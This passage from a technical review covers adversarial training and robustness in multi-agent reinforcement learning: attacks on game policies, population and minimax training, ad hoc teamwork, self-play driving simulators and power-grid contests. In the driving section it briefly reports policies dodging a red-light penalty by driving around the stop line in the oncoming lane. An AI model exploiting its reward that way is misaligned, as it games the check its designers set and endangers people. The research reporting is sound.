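To find out why, the researchers replaced the runner's reading of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value. The blinded runner beat the new blocker in 99% of games, but its losses to the ordinary blocker rose from 47% to 78%. The new blocker had therefore won by influencing what the runner observed, and information that helped in normal games had become a weakness. A blocker that lay still or moved at random won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to defeat the runner. In the penalty game, however, such opponents won 30 to 50% of games, so those victims were weak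 against unusual behaviour in general.

Some victims were harder to beat. A sumo wrestler loses if it falls, so the new opponent learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of three victims fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but the opponent won 62% and 45% of games against the other two, less than ordinary opponents did. The attack also worked poorly when four-legged robots played sumo. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an opponent does better when it controls more of the victim's observations. A humanoid opponent controls 24 of the numbers its victim observes, while a four-legged one controls 15. Four legs are also steadier than two, so this comparison does not isolate the cause.

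Gleave and colleagues tested only zero-sum games because even the best policy may be exploitable in a collaborative task such as driving. For example, a car that reliably brakes for pedestrians lets any pedestrian stop it, and few people would want to remove that weakness.

### Hardened against one opponent and beaten by the next

Gleave and colleagues then continued the runner's training against the blocker that had beaten it. This blocker's win rate fell from about 87% to about 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against the ordinary blocker. When they trained the runner against one of the two blockers, chosen at random for each game, it remembered more, though the ordinary blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48%.

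New opponents trained against the two retrained runners won at least as often as the first had, this time by tripping the runner. Retraining had apparently removed the runners' tendency to fall over at a strange sight but left other weaknesses. The single-robot experiments had a similar problem when researchers swapped adversaries between training runs.

Later work confirms part of this. According to *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022), Guo and colleagues found in 2021 that retraining against a strong attacker can protect a policy from weaker ones. But Guo and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the retrained policy, the test the runners had failed.

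Czempin and Gleave trained a policy against a population of opponents. Unlike Vinitsky and colleagues, they trained each opponent as much as the policy, so using $n$ opponents takes $n+1$ times as much training as self-play.

One of their two games was Laser Tag, in which two players on a grid score by hitting each other with a beam. Policies trained by self-play for 25 million steps lost to new attackers that had trained for fewer than 15 million steps on average. Attackers needed almost twice as many steps to beat a policy trained with a population of 80. Training with that population took 81 times as many steps as self-play, about 2 billion in total, and an attacker still beat the resulting policy with less than 2% of that number.

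The ranking also changes with how long the attackers train. Czempin and Gleave let them train for up to 50 million steps. The attackers eventually won on average against the population-trained policies, but their average score against the self-play policies fell after 20 million steps, probably because the attackers' training became unstable. Testing against only the final attackers would therefore have ranked self-play as more robust. The self-play policies also varied widely in quality, and some resisted attack well.

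In the second game, Simple Push, a defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and an aggressor has to work it out by watching. Attacks failed in the original version but succeeded once the players could send each other one of 50 meaningless signals, which a good player would ignore. In this modified version, training against two opponents protected the aggressor as well as training against 16. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the population size needed depends on how many distinct strategies a game allows, and this game has only a few.

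They consider the extra burden tolerable in many cases, partly because a defender can limit how often an attacker gets to practise. A company can do this for an online program, but a carmaker cannot limit how often commuters encounter its cars.

### Adapting while limiting exploitability

The policies in these tests stayed fixed while their opponents learned. A policy that keeps learning can exploit its opponent's habits, but it may also develop new weaknesses. *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition* (Shen and How, 2022) tests a way to limit these weaknesses. In its experiments, two agents control different joints of one simulated body, either a swimmer or a four-legged ant. One agent earns reward when the body moves forward and the other when it moves backward.

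The experiment had four steps:

1. Train five policies for each side, pairing them at random.
2. Train a new opponent to exploit the learner's five policies, then freeze it.
3. Record ten games between this opponent and the learner, 5,000 steps in all.
4. Build a model of the opponent from the recording and train the learner against the model. Meanwhile, train a second opponent to exploit the learner as it changes.

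The model in the fourth step is trained to reproduce the recorded moves, stay close to the five older opponent policies, and do well against the current learner. Staying close to the older policies keeps the learner from preparing only for the opponent it has just met. This works somewhat like the free opponent in a restricted Nash response, although Shen and How have no comparable guarantee.

In the table, adaptation measures success against the first opponent and robustness measures success against the second. Training directly against the first opponent scores 1 for adaptation and 0 for robustness. Training only against the five older policies scores 0 for adaptation and 1 for robustness.

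| Model of the opponent | Swimmer, adaptation | Swimmer, robustness | Ant, adaptation | Ant, robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three aims | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Without staying close to older policies | 0.67 | −0.92 | 0.76 | −0.60 |
| Without the recorded moves | −0.16 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| Without doing well against the learner | 0.52 | 1.07 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

With all three aims, the learner got at least half of the possible gain from adapting and kept most or all of its robustness. Without the older policies, it adapted a little better but became easier to exploit than if it had trained directly against the first opponent. The third aim made a large difference for the ant but no clear difference for the swimmer.

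Shen and How chose the weights of the three aims using the rewards against both test opponents, so these scores are probably somewhat optimistic. The second opponent adapts throughout the test, which few experiments allow, but its only objective is to make the learner fail.

### Partners who could ruin the task

In ad hoc teamwork, an agent must cooperate with partners it has never met, without agreed conventions. Plain max-min training can fail badly here because the worst possible partner is a saboteur. Suppose two cooks share a kitchen and one permanently blocks the only stove. An adversary free to choose the partner will always choose this one. Every policy for the other cook then earns 0, so training cannot distinguish better policies from worse ones.

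Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, limit the adversary to a set of partners who leave the learner some influence over the result. Let $J(\pi,k)$ be the reward that policy $\pi$ can expect with partner $k$, and let $\beta_k$ be the probability of meeting that partner. The objective is

$$\max_\pi\min_\beta\sum_k\beta_k\,J(\pi,k)$$

One partner in the set is a copy of the learner. For a fixed policy, the worst-case probabilities put all the weight on the partner with whom the learner scores lowest, so the objective is the ordinary max-min over a list of partners. Training differs in that each round shifts some probability towards partners with whom the learner scores badly, then improves the policy for the new mixture.

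The second version of the method uses minimax regret instead. No policy does well with a saboteur, so regret with one is zero and the designer does not have to exclude saboteurs in advance. But to calculate regret, the designer must find out how well the best policy for each partner would do.

#### Three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

The first test used a game small enough to compute exactly. Two players choose whether to cooperate or defect in each of three rounds. If both cooperate, each earns 4 points, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. The learner trained with nine simple partners, such as one that always defects and one that copies the learner's last move. Villin and colleagues then tested it with 512 new partners, each a random variation on one of the nine.

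| Training | Average, new partners | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min reward | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimax regret | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Equal chance of each partner | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Self-play | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |
| Random choices, no training | 7.47 | 2.18 | 5.20 |

The max-min policy mostly defects. A partner who always defects limits the learner to 1 point per round, so no policy can guarantee more than 3. The adversary concentrated on that partner, so the learner never practised with cooperative partners and did not learn how to respond to them. The max-min policy's regret of 9 is the same as that of a policy that always defects and is paired with a copy of itself, since each earns 3 points when cooperation would have earned it 12. The regret-trained policy's worst score was 0.22 points lower than the max-min policy's, but its largest regret was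 less than half as large.

Self-play did worse than random choices on all three measures, because it had learned conventions that only its own copies shared.

Villin and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the worst score can fall with new partners who resemble the old ones. With $T$ rounds, a largest reward of $r$ per round and a distance of $\varepsilon$ between old and new partners, the fall is less than $\varepsilon T^2r/2$. In this test the limit is $0.5\times9\times5/2=11.25$ points. The guaranteed score was only 3 before any fall, so the bound rules out no result, and the good scores on new partners are therefore an experimental finding.

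#### Cooking with strangers

The second test was a video game in which two cooks prepare tomato soup, and both earn 20 points for each dish they deliver. Each cook sees only the area nearby. The researchers trained ten partners with varying degrees of concern for the other player and aversion to losses, then trained ten more the same way from a different random start and kept these for testing. They also used scenarios from Melting Pot, a public test suite. The table gives averages over two kitchens and three training runs.

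| Training | New partners, average | New partners, worst | New partners, largest regret | Melting Pot, average | Melting Pot, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min reward | 196 | 66 | 266 | 274 | 225 |
| Minimax regret | 172 | 65 | 248 | 207 | 149 |
| Equal chance of each partner | 151 | 34 | 327 | 172 | 106 |
| Self-play | 117 | 7 | 368 | 101 | 29 |

Max-min training had the highest average score as well as the highest worst score. With the ten training partners, it averaged 267 and the equal-chance method 210, although the equal-chance method was optimizing exactly that average. Conservatism should have lowered max-min training's average, so the equal-chance method had evidently not found its own best policy. Villin and colleagues suspect that the shifting probabilities in max-min training act as a curriculum, giving the learner practice where it needs it. As with several of the single-robot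 results, part of the apparent robustness may come from better learning.

The regret version did not clearly outperform the reward version. With the new partners, the two had almost the same worst score, and the difference in largest regret was within the variation between runs. In the Melting Pot scenarios, the reward version did better on every measure, including regret. One possible reason is that the regret version needs an estimate of the best score for each partner, and the researchers spent 10 million training steps on each estimate. Ten partners therefore take 100 million steps, compared with the 40 million allowed for training the policy itself. The reward version needs no such estimates, but it relies on someone having kept saboteurs out of the set.

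These partners had memory and could respond to the learner's actions during a game, though they were not hostile. But they didn't learn from one game to the next, so the test cannot show whether a cautious cook would gradually teach a partner to leave all the work to it. The new partners also came from the same training procedure as the old ones, and people may differ from both in ways that the procedure does not produce.

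### Hostile traffic and self-interested traffic

Czempin and Gleave describe Adversarially Robust Control, a 2021 method by Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden for training a driving policy in simulation. It starts with a policy that imitates recorded driving. Other simulated vehicles learn to make the policy crash, and they succeeded even when limited to collisions it could have prevented. The method then retrains the policy against several of these vehicles while they keep learning. It also penalises the policy for departing from its original driving, because a policy adapted to attackers might drive poorly among ordinary vehicles.

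The alternative is to fill the road with drivers who are only trying to reach their destinations. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) introduces Gigaflow, a simulator that places up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians on one map. A single network controls them all, but each has its own destination and its own random reward weights for avoiding collisions, obeying signals and driving smoothly. As a result, some drive cautiously, some tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. The network controls each driver without access to the others' destinations or weights, so it has to handle uncertainty about their intentions.

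The training objective is an average over many kinds of driver. Unlike in domain randomization, the neighbouring drivers improve as the policy does. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. The policy outscored the best specialized systems on three driving benchmarks, none of which it had trained on.

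Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined the policy's collisions one by one. In one benchmark, Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. They judged that 104 were unavoidable because of how other vehicles moved, such as swerving straight into the car, and that 78 came from scenarios that began with a collision already under way. That leaves five that the policy could have avoided. They were judging their own policy, but they published videos of every case.

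The other vehicles in these benchmarks do not learn. One benchmark uses rule-based traffic, and the other two use versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, the formula that also controlled the simulated followers for the Nashville controllers. In Waymax, the vehicles follow paths that human drivers took, but the formula sets their speed. According to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), the most striking figure, more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, comes from a self-play test. It therefore measures how safely the policy drives among copies of itself.

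Sisask and colleagues used a similar approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the result in a real car. Their two networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and trained on 57 and 630 years of driving. On three sets of routes in the CARLA simulator, they scored between 17 and 30 out of 100, whereas Gigaflow had scored between 92 and 99. Much of the gap has little to do with other drivers. One network hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow's did, but the policies often left the planned route, had no incentive to stop at stop signs, and sometimes avoided a red-light penalty by driving around the stop line in the oncoming lane.

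Some failures did involve other drivers. The policy sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was approaching, and both cars braked without making room. In self-play, the approaching car runs the same network and may learn to resolve such a standoff, but CARLA's traffic had no such training. The policy also caused two collisions by failing to yield at a four-way stop.

Self-play is not always better than training one car at a time. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy trained among recorded and formula-driven cars with versions that also trained beside up to ten copies of themselves. The self-play versions averaged between 92.2 and 93.1 on six evaluations, comparable to the single-car policy, despite having twice as many updates. According to *SPACeR* (2025), self-play drivers may behave in ways that humans find unpredictable and fail to coordinate safely with people. It therefore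 rewards the policy for driving as a model of human drivers would. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a small amount of human data to self-play.

These studies do not settle whether hostile traffic prepares a policy better than self-interested traffic, because none of them trains a policy in each and tests both on the same roads.

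### Human drivers and power lines

The Nashville trial is the largest test described here in which the other agents could have adapted for their own ends. But its learned controllers had trained without an adversary, so the smoother traffic the organizers reported is not evidence for or against worst-case training.

An adversary is easier to justify in simulations of electricity grids, because storms and faults disconnect real power lines without warning. In the 2020 robustness contest of Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions led by the French grid operator RTE, controllers had to keep a simulated grid running while an opponent disconnected lines.

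However, the opponent attacks equipment and does not represent another controller. Suppose a neighbouring operator's software reroutes its own power whenever the first controller switches a line, which overloads a line the first controller was relying on. The overload arises only because the two controllers react to each other, without any equipment failing. A controller that does well against line outages could still handle this interaction badly.

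### The missing comparison

The table sorts the main experiments by how the controller trained and by what its counterparts did during the test.

| Experiment | Worst-case training | Counterparts learn during the test | Counterparts' aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained runners, Laser Tag | Yes | Yes | To make the controller lose |
| Safe adaptation | In part | Yes, one of two | To make the controller lose |
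| Cooking | Yes | No, but they react | To deliver soup |
| Self-play driving benchmarks | No | No | To follow a path or a rule |
| Nashville | No | Possibly | To get to work |

No experiment in the table combines worst-case training with other agents that learn and pursue their own goals. The cooking experiment comes closest, and its results favour max-min training, but its partners share the learner's goal and never change their behaviour.

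Researchers could fill this gap with the method that Gleave and colleagues used for attacks, which does not require the new opponent to be hostile. They could freeze a driving policy, train its neighbours to reach their own destinations quickly and safely, and then measure how well the frozen policy does among them. They could use this test to compare a policy trained against hostile traffic with one trained by self-play.

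The neighbours would need to be trained from several random starts, because in a situation like the crossing game they may learn either to go first or to give way. The order of training could also matter, since drivers that have already learned to push past a cautious car may take longer to respond to one that holds its ground. Human drivers would still require a separate test, but the simulated version needs only tools these researchers already have.
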